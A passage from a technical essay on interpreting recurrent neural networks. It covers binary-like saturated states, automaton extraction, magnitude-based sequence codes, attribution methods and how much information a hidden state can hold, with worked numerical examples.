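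The best-known method, k-means, assigns each hidden state to the nearest of k centres. With eight times as many clusters as automaton states, it separated the true states perfectly in 58% of the networks. Average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. Another method, mean shift, separated them perfectly in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it sometimes produced about 1,500 clusters for 2,500 hidden states, and clusters that small are almost bound to be unambiguous.

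Extra clusters can be needed even when a network has learned the correct automaton, because it may represent one automaton state in several ways, depending for example on which symbol led to it, as in the one-unit-per-pair construction of Svete and Cotterell. When Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata from the perfect clusterings and merged equivalent states, they recovered the true automata. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, also extracted faithful automata from networks trained on all the Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages. Extraction worked better when training continued after the network had learned its language perfectly. One possible explanation is that the weights kept growing, which brings a network closer to its saturated limit.

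Some evidence suggests that saturation makes clusters cleaner. ReLU networks, whose outputs have no upper limit, had the most ambiguous clusters on average. Muškardin and colleagues suggest that tanh units form clusters near their extremes, although they did not measure saturation. In a separate experiment, they built saturated tanh networks directly from automata, added noise to the weights and retrained them. Among the 95 that reached perfect accuracy, the same k-means method separated the states perfectly in 90. Their accuracy may partly explain this result, since ambiguity generally fell during training as accuracy rose.

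Different clusters can have the same signs. If a unit's outputs gather around 0.3 and 0.8, for example, both clusters are positive. Muškardin and colleagues did not check whether their clusters matched sign patterns. The noise-trained networks in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* come closer to a sign code, since their active units were almost binary and their states returned to their clusters after small disturbances.

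Regular languages also favour discrete states, because a perfect solution needs only finitely many. There is much less evidence from natural text. Muškardin and colleagues mention an earlier study that derived a state diagram from an Elman network trained on a language task, but that network had only two hidden units.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Some networks depend on magnitudes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating, the network receives its previous output as input. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of the sequences without error, those with 64 units 97%, and larger ones nearly all.

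The smallest networks give each symbol a fixed direction in the hidden state and mark its position by its size. Early symbols are large and later ones progressively smaller. A toy version with a single number and only two symbols, + and -, shows how this works. Let the first symbol contribute ±0.5, the second ±0.25, the third ±0.125 and the fourth ±0.0625. The sequence + - - + is then

0.5 - 0.25 - 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.1875

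The total is positive, so the first symbol is +. Subtracting 0.5 leaves -0.3125, so the second symbol is -. Adding 0.25 leaves -0.0625, so the third is also -, and adding 0.125 leaves 0.0625, so the fourth is +. Replacing the total with its sign would therefore preserve only the first symbol and erase the other three.

A GRU produces this pattern by closing its gates gradually. In Csordás and colleagues' version of the GRU, a gate near 0 keeps the old state. As the 64-unit network read a sequence, its gates closed slowly and together, so each symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. When the network repeats the sequence, it outputs the symbol with the largest scale, then receives that symbol as input and removes it from the hidden state, which leaves the next symbol with the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

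They tested the explanation by trying to edit the stored sequence. For the onion code, they learned a vector E for each symbol and a scale for each position j. To replace one symbol with another, they changed the hidden state by

s_j ⊙ (E[new] - E[old]), where s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

The vectors g, γ, β and b are learned, and the power of γ makes the scale shrink with position. The edit succeeds if the network then repeats the sequence with only the intended change. The researchers compared this edit with two others that assume different positions, or pairs of neighbouring positions, occupy separate sets of directions in the hidden state.

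| Units | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Only the onion edit worked on the two smallest networks. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removed the learned change of scale with position, accuracy dropped to 21%. In a 1,024-unit network, individual gates closed sharply at different times, so different units stored different positions. The onion edit also works on such networks, probably because a mixture of learned scales can imitate the sharp gates, so its success doesn't mean that they rely on an onion code.

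Even the smallest network, with 48 signs, had enough sign patterns for the task, since 45 bits can number all of the roughly 2 × 10^13 possible sequences. But a code that packs sequences into the signs that tightly would be hard to write and read with weighted sums. Giving every combination of symbol and position its own direction would take 270 directions. The onion code needs only 30, and it suits the task, which requires reading the symbols out in order.

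The onion code is a clear counterexample to the idea that trained networks always store information in signs, but it comes from an artificial task. It can't easily supply the sixth symbol without removing the five before it, so it would suit few of the things a language model has to remember. The gates also matter, because a nearly closed GRU gate copies a small value almost unchanged, whereas an Elman unit has to pass it through tanh again at every step. Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether such codes are useful in models trained on more complex data.

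### Discrete behaviour without stable states

A network can also produce discrete behaviour without keeping a stable value for each discrete state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained plain recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing each symbol. In the simplest model they used, the first state has a 99% chance of producing symbol 1, and the second has a 99% chance of producing symbol 3. The chance of switching is 5% per step, so each state lasts 20 steps on average.

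The networks received random noise as input and were trained to produce sequences with the same statistics as the hidden Markov model's. Without input, the trained networks always settled at a single resting point. They did not have a stable resting point for each of the Markov model's hidden states, as a latch has for each of its two values. With noise, the network's hidden state moved around a closed loop, passing slowly through regions that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them.

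In the network that imitated the two-state model, Torre and colleagues traced the switching to two groups of three "kick" units and two larger populations, totaling about 70 units, that accumulate the noise. The kick units are off while the hidden state stays in a slow region. As noise builds up, their pre-activations approach zero, and once they turn on, they drive the network to the other region. Silencing the kick units trapped the network in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot.

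Networks trained on chains with three to five hidden states still had two slow regions, not one for each state. They represented the finer differences in output probability through the angle between the loop and the output matrix's readout directions.

These networks used ReLU units, which have no upper limit where they could saturate, so the study can't show what tanh units would do. They also generated sequences from noise, whereas a language model reads a given text. But the study does show that a network trained on a discrete source need not have one stable state for each state of the source. The accumulated noise is a graded quantity, and replacing the populations' outputs with on-off values would discard information about how close the network is to switching.

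### Graded beliefs about a hidden source

Predicting the output of a hidden Markov model calls for a different kind of graded state. The reader sees the symbols but not the Markov model's state, so the best prediction depends on the reader's belief, which is the probability of each state given the symbols read so far.

Suppose a source has two states, A and B, and switches with a probability of 5% at each step. It produces x 60% of the time in state A and 40% of the time in state B, and otherwise produces y. Let h be the probability of A minus the probability of B, so that h runs from -1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the exact update is

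h_t = tanh(artanh(0.9 h_{t-1}) ± 0.203)

with a plus for x and a minus for y. The factor 0.9 allows for a possible switch, and 0.203 is half the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. When h is small, artanh(0.9h) is close to 0.9h, so a single Elman unit comes close to the exact calculation:

h_t = tanh(0.9 h_{t-1} ± 0.203)

If h starts at 0 and four x's follow, the exact belief rises to 0.20, 0.37, 0.50 and 0.59, and the unit's output rises to 0.20, 0.37, 0.49 and 0.57. The unit's self-weight is below 1, so it isn't a latch. Even an endless run of x's would raise the unit's output only to 0.66 and the exact belief only to 0.81, so neither would count as saturated at a threshold of 0.9.

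The two sign-replacement tests would affect this unit very differently. The correct probability that the next symbol is x is 0.5 + 0.09h. With signs at the readout only, the prediction would always be 0.59 or 0.41, which is overconfident but usually raises the loss only slightly. At h = 0.2, for example, the loss would rise by about 0.015 bits. With signs at every step, the first symbol would fix the sign permanently. If the old state is +1, a y gives a pre-activation of 0.9 - 0.203, which is still positive, so the sign would stay the same however many y's followed.

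The strength of the evidence determines how binary the belief becomes. If the source produces x 99% of the time in state A and 1% of the time in state B, each symbol adds or subtracts 2.30. From even odds, one x takes h to 0.98, and one contrary symbol is enough to reverse the sign. A sign unit would track this source almost as well as a graded one.

A sign vector could still be useful when evidence is weak, because several units could encode the belief in steps, like the digits of a binary number. But the network would have to learn to update those units together, while one unsaturated unit does nearly the same job.

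Some work suggests that recurrent networks accumulate evidence in this way when they read text. Torre and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained to classify sentiment added up their inputs along a line attractor, a continuous line of states at which a network can rest. The position along this line can record how positive or negative a text has been so far. This doesn't show that the position is an accurate probability, or that a language model would do the same.

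### Different codes for different parts of a text

Ordinary text probably requires more than one kind of code. A bracket or quotation mark is decisive evidence that the network may have to keep through many distracting characters, which favours a unit that latches near ±1. The topic and tone of a passage emerge from many weak clues, which favours a unit that adds them up in a graded value. Repeating a name or a string of digits requires order as well as content, and a small gated network might store that in the magnitudes of its units.

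Wider networks may rely less on activation magnitudes. The larger GRUs in Csordás and colleagues' study had room to store different positions in different units, and Göring and colleagues' classifiers could be read from their signs only when they were wide and deep enough. Both results suggest that whether a network can run on signs alone may depend on its size, but neither shows that a large language model would pass the harsher sign test.

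Because one hidden state may combine several codes, the average change in loss could be misleading. Brackets are rare in a novel, so a network could lose track of all of them with little effect on its average loss. Measuring the change for each kind of symbol as well would make a sign-replacement test more informative. If the loss rose on ordinary words but not on closing brackets and quotation marks, that would suggest the hidden state combines binary flags for open brackets and quotations with a graded record of the topic.

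## What a binary-like state does for explanation

The argument that a binary-like state makes a network easier to explain has three steps. A unit with only two values can be read as the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the old state and the current symbol are also binary, the unit's update is a logical rule. Together, the rules for all the units form a program that a person could read. The bracket flag described earlier passes every step. Its question is whether the text is inside brackets, its rule is

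new flag = open OR (old flag AND NOT close)

and that one line is the whole program.

Each step of this argument can fail in a trained language model, because a bit may mean nothing by itself, a rule may have hundreds of inputs, and the program may have too many states to list. The argument also assumes that the network's computation depends only on the signs of its units, which no one appears to have shown for an ordinary recurrent language model.

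### Units that people can read

Karpathy and colleagues looked for meaningful cells by colouring each character of a text according to the tanh of a cell's value. Besides the quotation cell, they found cells that turned on inside comments, inside strings, and inside the parentheses after an "if" in source code. Training carried error signals back at most 100 characters, but the quotation cell worked over spans of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that these cells first develop on short passages and then generalize to longer ones.

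The colours can make a cell look more binary than it is. Cells at 2 and 5 have tanh values of 0.964 and 0.9999, which appear as almost the same colour. Karpathy and colleagues did not test how changing the cells' values affected the predictions. Their LSTM did beat a model limited to the previous 20 characters at predicting special characters that require long-range memory. The network must therefore have kept track of the information needed to predict them, but not necessarily in the cells that looked meaningful.

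An intervention provides evidence that one unit tracks sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a language model on reviews, one byte at a time. The model was a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units, a variant in which the current symbol changes the recurrent weights. After the network had read a film review, the value of one cell usually fell into one of two groups, depending on whether the review was positive or negative. A threshold on this cell classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes how to control the network's writing by fixing the unit's output at +1 for positive text and at -1 for negative text.

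The sentiment unit's values fall into two groups at the end of a review, but during the review its value follows the sentiment of the current passage, so the unit is not quite binary. The intervention shows that the unit can set the tone of the text, but it does not rule out that other units hold much of the same information. Training a sentiment classifier on the other 4,095 units would test this.

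The best example of readable units working together concerns grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, "cabinet". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found that two "number units" did most of the work of carrying this information over long distances. Other units, which they had independently shown to track sentence structure, partly controlled the number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes one of these syntax units, whose activity followed the link between the main subject and its verb across various sentence constructions. An idealized version of the rule is

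new number = old number, if the subject still awaits its verb; otherwise the number of the current noun

This is close to a small program that a network learned from ordinary text. The rule is incomplete, however, because the number units carry most, but not all, of the information, and the syntax units only partly control them.

All these examples come from LSTMs, whose gates can protect a cell's value, so they are weak evidence about the units of an Elman network. A unit can also be readable without being binary. Karpathy and colleagues' line-length cell is graded, and so is another cell whose activation grows with the indentation of source code. Both have a clear meaning, but keeping only their signs would destroy most of it.

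### Bits that mean nothing alone

In the two-unit quotation network described earlier, neither unit alone indicates whether the text is inside a quotation. Codes in which no single unit indicates a given property become more likely as the number of states grows. Suppose a network has k bits, uses all 2^k patterns, and assigns them to its states at random. For a property that holds in exactly half of the states, the chance that at least one bit matches it, directly or with its values reversed, falls very quickly as k grows.

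| Bits | States | Chance that one bit matches the property |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.06% |

The output matrix and the recurrent weights can only add up contributions from units, so a property that directly affects the next symbol is most useful if a weighted sum of units can represent it. Training therefore favours codes in which a property is spread over several units but is still easy to recover with a weighted sum. Examples are the code in the quotation network and the code for verb phrase depth in Shibata and colleagues' LSTM.

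Someone who inspects units one at a time could miss a property of this kind. Searching for weighted sums would find it, but the explanation would then involve many units instead of matching each unit to one simple question.

### Rules with hundreds of inputs

Even if every bit has a meaning, the threshold rules that connect them can be hard to read. A rule that depends on three bits of the previous state is short enough to write in words, but one that depends on hundreds usually isn't.

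Translating a threshold rule into AND and OR can make it even longer. For example, a unit might turn on when at least 11 of 21 bits are on. Writing that rule as a list of conditions joined by OR, each naming the bits that must be on, takes 352,716 conditions, one for every choice of 11 bits from 21. A trained unit usually has unequal weights, so its rule can't be stated as a simple count.

Dropping the small weights makes the rule shorter but less accurate. Suppose a unit has ten inputs with weights of 0.5 and 490 with weights of 0.02. The small weights add up to 9.8 and the large ones to 5, so the small weights could together outweigh the large ones. If the 490 bits were independent and evenly split between -1 and +1, their weighted sum would typically be only about 0.44 in size. A rule based on the ten large weights would then usually be right, but one would have to measure how often it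 failed on real text.

Some people hope to avoid this trade-off by turning the network into a logic circuit. They would restrict the weights to -1, 0 and 1 and the units to two values. Each weighted sum then becomes a count, which ordinary adder circuits can compute, and another circuit compares the count with the threshold. Chip-design software could simplify the result by removing gates that have no effect. Researchers have already trained character-level LSTMs with binary weights and activations, so coarse values don't rule out language modelling.

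A circuit is useful even if no person reads it, because a program can check it. A satisfiability solver, which searches for true-or-false values that make a formula true, could look for any hidden state in which a closing bracket fails to clear the bracket flag. If it found none, that would prove that a closing bracket clears the flag in every possible text, which no amount of testing could do. If it found one, the failure might still never occur, because the network might never reach that state.

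Size is the main obstacle to reading the circuit. Counting n bits takes up to about n full adders, each made of five gates. A layer of 600 units, each connected to all the others, would therefore need about 1.8 million gates before simplification. Setting 90% of the weights to zero would still leave about 180,000 gates. Heavily pruned networks have produced readable circuits for toy problems, such as repeating an input two steps late, but a language model's computation is far more complex. A network with coarse units may also need many more units to predict equally well, and several features may still share the same bits.

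### Extracting an automaton

One can replace the whole network with an automaton, a list of states and transitions, instead of explaining each unit. The list needs only the states that the network visits, which is at most a million for a text of a million characters. But if the network never returned to the same state, the list would be a transcript of the text, so a useful automaton has to treat many different histories as equivalent.

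Merrill and Tsilivis do this by merging states. They applied the method to Elman networks with 100 tanh units, trained to recognize the seven Tomita languages, which use only two letters. The method begins with a tree that has one state for every prefix of the strings in a small sample. Each state records whether the network accepts or rejects the prefix, along with the network's hidden state at that point. The method merges two states if their decisions agree and the cosine similarity of their hidden states is above a threshold. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can process strings that were not in the sample. Finally, minimization combines any states that accept exactly the same continuations.

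Merrill and Tsilivis used a similarity threshold of 0.99 in most of their experiments. In a vector of 100 signs, flipping one sign reduces the similarity to 0.98, so in the saturated limit this threshold merges only identical states. They prove that if the network is close enough to saturation, merged states still have the same signs. With 100 units and this threshold, the proof requires the absolute outputs in each hidden state to have a standard deviation below about 3% of their average. They didn't check whether their networks met this condition, because a strict threshold followed by minimization worked without the check.

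From samples of 300 strings, the method found the smallest correct automaton for six of the languages in every run. These automata had between one and four states and could replace a network with 2^100 possible sign vectors. For Tomita 7, the method succeeded in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%, whereas a method based on k-means clustering scored 57%.

Part of this large reduction comes from minimization, which discards information about how the network works. For strings that repeat "ab", merging produced a correct automaton with redundant states, and minimization reduced it to two states. These describe which strings the network accepts, but they don't show which units store the last letter or whether the network stores it in several ways.

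The benefit of longer training also appeared in the number of states before minimization, which tended to fall as training continued. The weight norm grew during this time, as an explanation based on saturation requires, but that doesn't prove that saturation caused the states to merge.

Natural text is a much harder case. A language model gives probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting, so merging two states requires deciding how similar their predictions must be. The automaton could also be enormous. A model that predicts from the previous 20 characters is already a kind of automaton, with those characters as its state. Karpathy and colleagues' 20-character model took up 3 gigabytes, while their largest recurrent networks took up 11 megabytes. Their best recurrent networks also predicted both *War and Peace* and the Linux source code better than the 20-character model did. A recurrent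 network can be compact because it doesn't have to list its states, as an automaton does.

### Training a network to have few states

Another approach is to make the network use a small set of states from the start. Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, add a step to the usual recurrent update. The network first computes a provisional hidden state u_t. It then compares u_t with k learned vectors s_1, ..., s_k, called centroids, and gives each one the weight

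α_i = exp(u_t · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_t · s_j / τ)

The new hidden state is a weighted average of the centroids. The constant τ controls how concentrated the weights are. As τ approaches 0, all the weight goes to one centroid, and a network without a separate cell state becomes a finite automaton.

Wang and Niepert tested this on the five Tomita languages that an ordinary GRU with 100 units learned perfectly within an hour. The networks had 50 centroids available but used only as many as the smallest correct automaton has states. Taking the most frequent transition for each centroid and symbol gave that automaton in every case.

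These states are discrete, but the units aren't necessarily binary. A centroid can lie anywhere, so its entries could be 0.3 or 0.8. Extracting an automaton therefore requires a few well-separated states, and saturation is only one way to get them.

An LSTM can move information out of the regularized hidden state and into its cell state. Wang and Niepert trained LSTMs to recognize strings with balanced brackets nested up to five deep and tested them on brackets nested 20 deep in strings of up to 1,000 characters. With the larger of two training sets, an ordinary LSTM whose gates took the cell state as input had an error rate of 54%, compared with 2% for the regularized version. The regularized network used mainly two centroids, one for acceptance and one for rejection, and kept a count of open brackets in a cell that changed in steps of 1. It can therefore be explained as an automaton with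 a counter, which is simpler than one with a separate state for every depth.

A regularized LSTM with ten centroids, trained to classify film reviews, had an error rate of 9.2%, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary LSTM. The words most likely to lead to one centroid were "no", "worst", "terrible" and "poorly", while those for another included "loved" and "definitely". Other centroids were harder to interpret, such as one whose words included "not", "or", "italian" and "never". Regularized networks without a cell state did worse, with error rates of 13.6% for a GRU and 31.9% for a plain recurrent network. Classifying reviews takes much less detail than predicting their next words, so it is uncertain how readable such states would be in a language model that predicts well.

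### Why gradients mislead at saturated units

When a program is too large to read in full, we can still try to find which inputs caused a particular output. A common method uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Gradients can be badly misleading when a unit is saturated.

Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

h = tanh(4a + 4b - 2)

The unit h = tanh(4a + 4b − 2), where a and b are each 0 or 1, computes OR because h is near +1 if either input is 1 and near −1 if both are 0. When both inputs are 1, the pre-activation is 6 and the gradient with respect to either input is about 0.0001, so neither input appears to matter. Setting one input to 0 changes h by only 0.04, because the other is enough to keep the unit on, but setting both to 0 changes it by 1.96.

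The problem grows over several steps. Suppose the bracket flag is off, and the network reads an opening bracket followed by five ordinary characters. Removing the bracket would change the flag's final value by 2, yet the gradient of that value with respect to the bracket is about 5 × 10^-14. The gradient is this small because it is a product of small slopes, which also makes long memories hard to learn. The more reliably a unit stores a bit, the smaller these slopes are, and the less a gradient-based explanation can show about where the bit came from.

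Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids relying on the gradient at a single point. It chooses a baseline input and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averaging the gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the change in the input. For the OR unit, with a baseline of a = b = 0, the credit for a is

∫ 4(1 - tanh²(8α - 2)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

which is 0.98. The credit for b is the same, so the two add up to the full change of 1.96.

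DeepLIFT, another method, gives the same result here without following a path. It replaces the slope of tanh with the ratio of the change in output to the change in pre-activation. From the baseline to the actual input, the pre-activation rises by 8 and the output by 1.96, a ratio of 0.245. Each input contributes 4 to the change in pre-activation, so each receives a credit of 0.98.

Both methods recover the total effect but not the rule. If the unit's constant is -6 instead of -2, the unit computes AND, so it is on only when both inputs are 1.

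| At a = b = 1 | OR unit | AND unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each input | 0.0001 | 0.28 |
| Change from removing one input | 0.04 | 1.93 |
| Change from removing both | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Integrated gradients, credit for each input | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT, credit for each input | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two units receive identical credits, although either input is enough in one and both are necessary in the other. Removing the inputs one at a time and together would distinguish the two units. Such a test is easy to define when each input has two values, but n inputs have 2^n combinations.

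Integrated gradients is also harder to compute for a saturated unit. Software estimates the average from a limited number of points on the line. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate for the OR unit is 0.96, close to the correct value. If the weights and bias are ten times as large, the unit jumps between its extremes over a very short stretch of the line, and the ten points miss almost all of it. The estimate falls to 0.01, while the correct credit is 1.00. In the saturated limit, any points that miss the jump give a credit of exactly zero.

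Choosing a baseline is also difficult, because a language model has no natural "empty" character and a saturated network never reaches a hidden state of all zeros after it starts reading. Even the line between two states that do occur passes through states that don't, because a unit that moves from -1 to +1 crosses the middle of its range. The credits therefore depend partly on how the network would behave in states it never reaches.

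*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces integrated gradients with a method called RelP for transformers. The paper notes that integrated gradients is noisy in deep models and needs several backward passes, ten in its experiments, whereas RelP needs one. RelP treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to give the correct output for the current input. Applied to tanh, this would credit each input of the OR unit with 0.67 and each input of the AND unit with 1.93. These values distinguish the two units, but removing one input of the OR unit causes a change of only 0.04, far less than 0.67.

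### A language model with no squashing function

One can also avoid saturation altogether by building a recurrent language model without tanh. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, use the update

h_t = W_x h_{t-1} + b_x

where the current character x selects both the matrix W_x and the vector b_x. There is no squashing function in the recurrent layer, so each step is just a matrix multiplication and an addition. The network can still do more than an ordinary linear one because different characters apply different matrices.

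The gain is an exact account of every prediction. The score for each possible next character is a fixed bias plus one contribution from each earlier character and one from the initial state. The contribution of the character at step s to the scores at step t is

V W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} ... W_{x_{s+1}} b_{x_s}

where V is the output matrix. In "annual revenue", for example, the network has to choose how to continue after "reve". The contributions from "reve" alone favour "r", as in "reverse". Adding the contributions from "annual" tips the balance to "n", as in "revenue". Since the contributions simply add up, there is no baseline to choose and nothing to estimate.

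When large enough, this network performed as well as the usual designs on Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text with only 27 different characters. The table gives losses in bits per character.

| Maximum number of weights | Input-switched network | Plain recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 320,000 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| 1,280,000 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

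It did less well on the Billion Word Benchmark, which has a much larger set of characters. Its best loss there was 1.36 bits per character with 41 million weights, compared with 1.1 for an LSTM with 44 million. Each character needs its own matrix, so a large character set requires either small matrices or a very large network. Switching matrices was still essential to the results on Text8, where a linear network that used the same matrix for every character had a loss of 3.1 bits per character, or 2.15 with a nonlinear readout.

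The exact account does not show what each character does through its matrix. Suppose a single unit starts at 1, a quotation mark multiplies it by -1, every other character multiplies it by 1, and all the vectors b_x are zero. The unit then tracks quotations perfectly, with +1 outside a quotation and -1 inside. But the formula attributes the unit's value entirely to the initial state, because the quotation marks act only through their matrices. Foerster and colleagues point out that each contribution includes the effects of the matrices that come after it. The contributions show what reached the output, but explaining how later characters changed it also requires studying the matrices.

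Foerster and colleagues did this completely in one small case. They trained a network with 35 units to track how deeply two kinds of bracket were nested, up to a depth of five, and to report each count one step late. The individual units were not binary and had no obvious meaning. After a suitable change of coordinates, however, the state became an almost perfectly binary row of zeros with four ones, two marking the current counts and two marking the counts to report. An opening square bracket moved one of the ones along by one place. Of the 35 dimensions, 11 had no noticeable effect.

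### Whether single units are the right parts

That change of coordinates is only possible because the network has no squashing function. Without one, any rotation of the hidden state gives an equivalent network, so the individual units have no special role. Tanh acts on each unit separately, so rotating the hidden state first would change the result. This is a reason to look for meaning in the individual units of an Elman network, whether or not they saturate.

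Arora and colleagues found evidence for this reasoning in transformers. They looked for the smallest set of units that controls subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. To test a set, they replaced the values of all the other units they were considering with averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained. About 100 units, measured immediately after the nonlinear function, were enough to control the model's behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results. When they used the same layers' outputs after a further matrix had mixed the units together, they needed sets about 100 times as large.

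Single units can also have a strong effect. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", changing one unit switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 examples. But a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. For the Dallas question, 257 units were important, of which 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions were selected.

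These results may not carry over to saturated tanh networks. If most units in a layer are near zero for a given input, one can ignore them. A saturated unit is never near zero, so every unit adds or subtracts its full weight at every step. Replacing a binary unit with its average is also a stranger intervention. If the unit is near +1 half the time and near −1 the other half, its average is 0, a value it almost never takes.

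More complicated readouts can find properties that single units and weighted sums miss, but their success is weaker evidence of how the network works. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a common test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The test copies part of the hidden state from one input into the network's run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Before copying, it may transform the hidden state to separate the algorithm's variables. They prove that if this transformation can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm under mild assumptions. In experiments, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on a task they had never learned.

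If every text in a test set leads to a different sign vector, a lookup table can recover any property of those texts from the signs, even one that the network never uses. Recovering a property from the signs is therefore informative only if the readout is simple, such as a single unit or a short weighted sum, and changing those signs changes the network's predictions in the expected way.

A binary state does make it easier to show what a network has forgotten. Sutter and colleagues' proof assumes that different inputs lead to different hidden states. That assumption fails in a network whose state consists only of signs, because many texts must eventually share a sign vector, and from then on no readout, however complex, can tell them apart. If two texts that differ only in an early name reach the same sign vector, the network has certainly lost the name. In an unsaturated network, the last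 decimal places of the hidden state could still hold a trace of it.

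## How many bits a saturated hidden state can hold

How much a network can remember before different texts start to share a sign vector depends on how many bits the sign vector holds.

### At most one bit per unit

A vector of N signs has 2^N possible values, so specifying one takes N bits. A state of 512 two-valued units can therefore hold at most 512 bits about the text read so far. Computers usually store each unit as a 32-bit number, so the same state takes up 16,384 bits of storage, 32 times as much.

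Both figures follow from a rule in Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*. A recurrent network with D units of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states, however it updates its state. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this rule to show where recurrent networks must be larger than transformers. Small transformers can check a counter that runs up to 2^(2^n), while a recurrent network needs about 2^n bits of state to keep such a counter. For n = 10, that is 1,024 two-valued units.

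512 bits can hold only a short stretch of text. Storing an arbitrary string of the 87 distinct characters in *War and Peace* takes 6.44 bits per character, so 512 bits can hold 79 characters. Real text is more predictable. If an ideal code needed 1.5 bits per character, roughly the loss of the better character models described earlier, 512 bits would hold about 340 characters. A network that retains anything from further back must have dropped some detail from the text in between.

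A saturated tanh unit can hold more than one bit. About 3.4 million 32-bit numbers have an absolute value between 0.9 and 1, so a unit that is always saturated at a threshold of 0.9 could hold up to 21.7 bits. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 only when the pre-activation exceeds about 9. Below that, a saturated unit is limited to one bit only if the rest of the network does not use its magnitude or if noise obscures it. An LSTM can exceed one bit per unit even in the saturated limit, because its cells can act as counters.

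### Rare signals and repeated ones

A network reaches the ceiling of N bits only if all 2^N sign vectors are equally common. Otherwise, the information in the sign vector is its entropy,

-Σ p(s) log2 p(s)

where p(s) is the share of the time that the network is in sign vector s. In an ordinary network, which has no randomness and always starts from the same state, all of this entropy is information about the text.

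Units that rarely change lower the total. By the single-unit formula given earlier, a unit that is positive 2% of the time carries at most 0.14 bits, so it takes at least eight such units to carry one bit. Dependence between units lowers the total further. Suppose a network has 50 units, exactly one of which is positive at any time, and each is positive 2% of the time. Their separate entropies add up to 7.07 bits, but the group has only 50 possible patterns and so carries 5.64 bits. The network that Svete and Cotterell built from an automaton, with one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol, has a code of this kind.

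Units that often have the same sign carry partly redundant information. If two units are each positive half the time, together they carry 1 bit plus the entropy of whether their signs match.

| Share of the time that the two units agree | Bits carried together |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 1.81 |
| 90% | 1.47 |
| 99% | 1.08 |
| 100% | 1 |

Comparing units in pairs can miss some of this repetition. Suppose two units are independent and each is positive half the time, and a third is positive exactly when their signs differ. Any two of the three are then independent, but the three together hold only 2 bits.

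For example, a network of 512 units might have 200 that are stuck, 212 that are positive 2% of the time and 100 that are positive half the time. The stuck units carry no information, the rarely positive ones carry at most 30 bits in total, and the balanced ones carry at most 100. The state can then hold at most 130 bits, and correlations between units would lower that limit.

Repetition makes stored bits more reliable, however. If noise flips each unit's sign 5% of the time, a majority vote over three independent copies of a bit is wrong only 0.7% of the time. A network that needs reliable bits might therefore do better to store each one in several units than to store as many different bits as possible.

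### A whole string in one number

Graded values can in principle remove the ceiling altogether. The Turing machine construction in Siegelmann and Sontag's *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) relies on storing a stack of bits, however long, in a single number between 0 and 1. If s_1 is the bit on top of the stack, s_2 the one below it, and so on, the number is

g = Σ (2s_i + 1)/4^i

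This construction writes the stack as a fraction in base 4 that uses only the digits 1 and 3. Its units leave values between 0 and 1 unchanged and clip all others to that range. The network can then add, read and remove a bit with simple sums.

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Put a bit s on top | g/4 + (2s + 1)/4 |
| Read the top bit | clip(4g - 2) |
| Remove a top bit s | 4g - 2s - 1 |

For example, the stack 1, 0, 1 is encoded as g = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.859. Here 4g - 2 is above 1, so it clips to 1, the top bit. Removing that bit leaves g = 0.4375. Now 4g - 2 is negative, so it clips to 0, the next bit. Removing that bit leaves 0.75, the code for a single 1.

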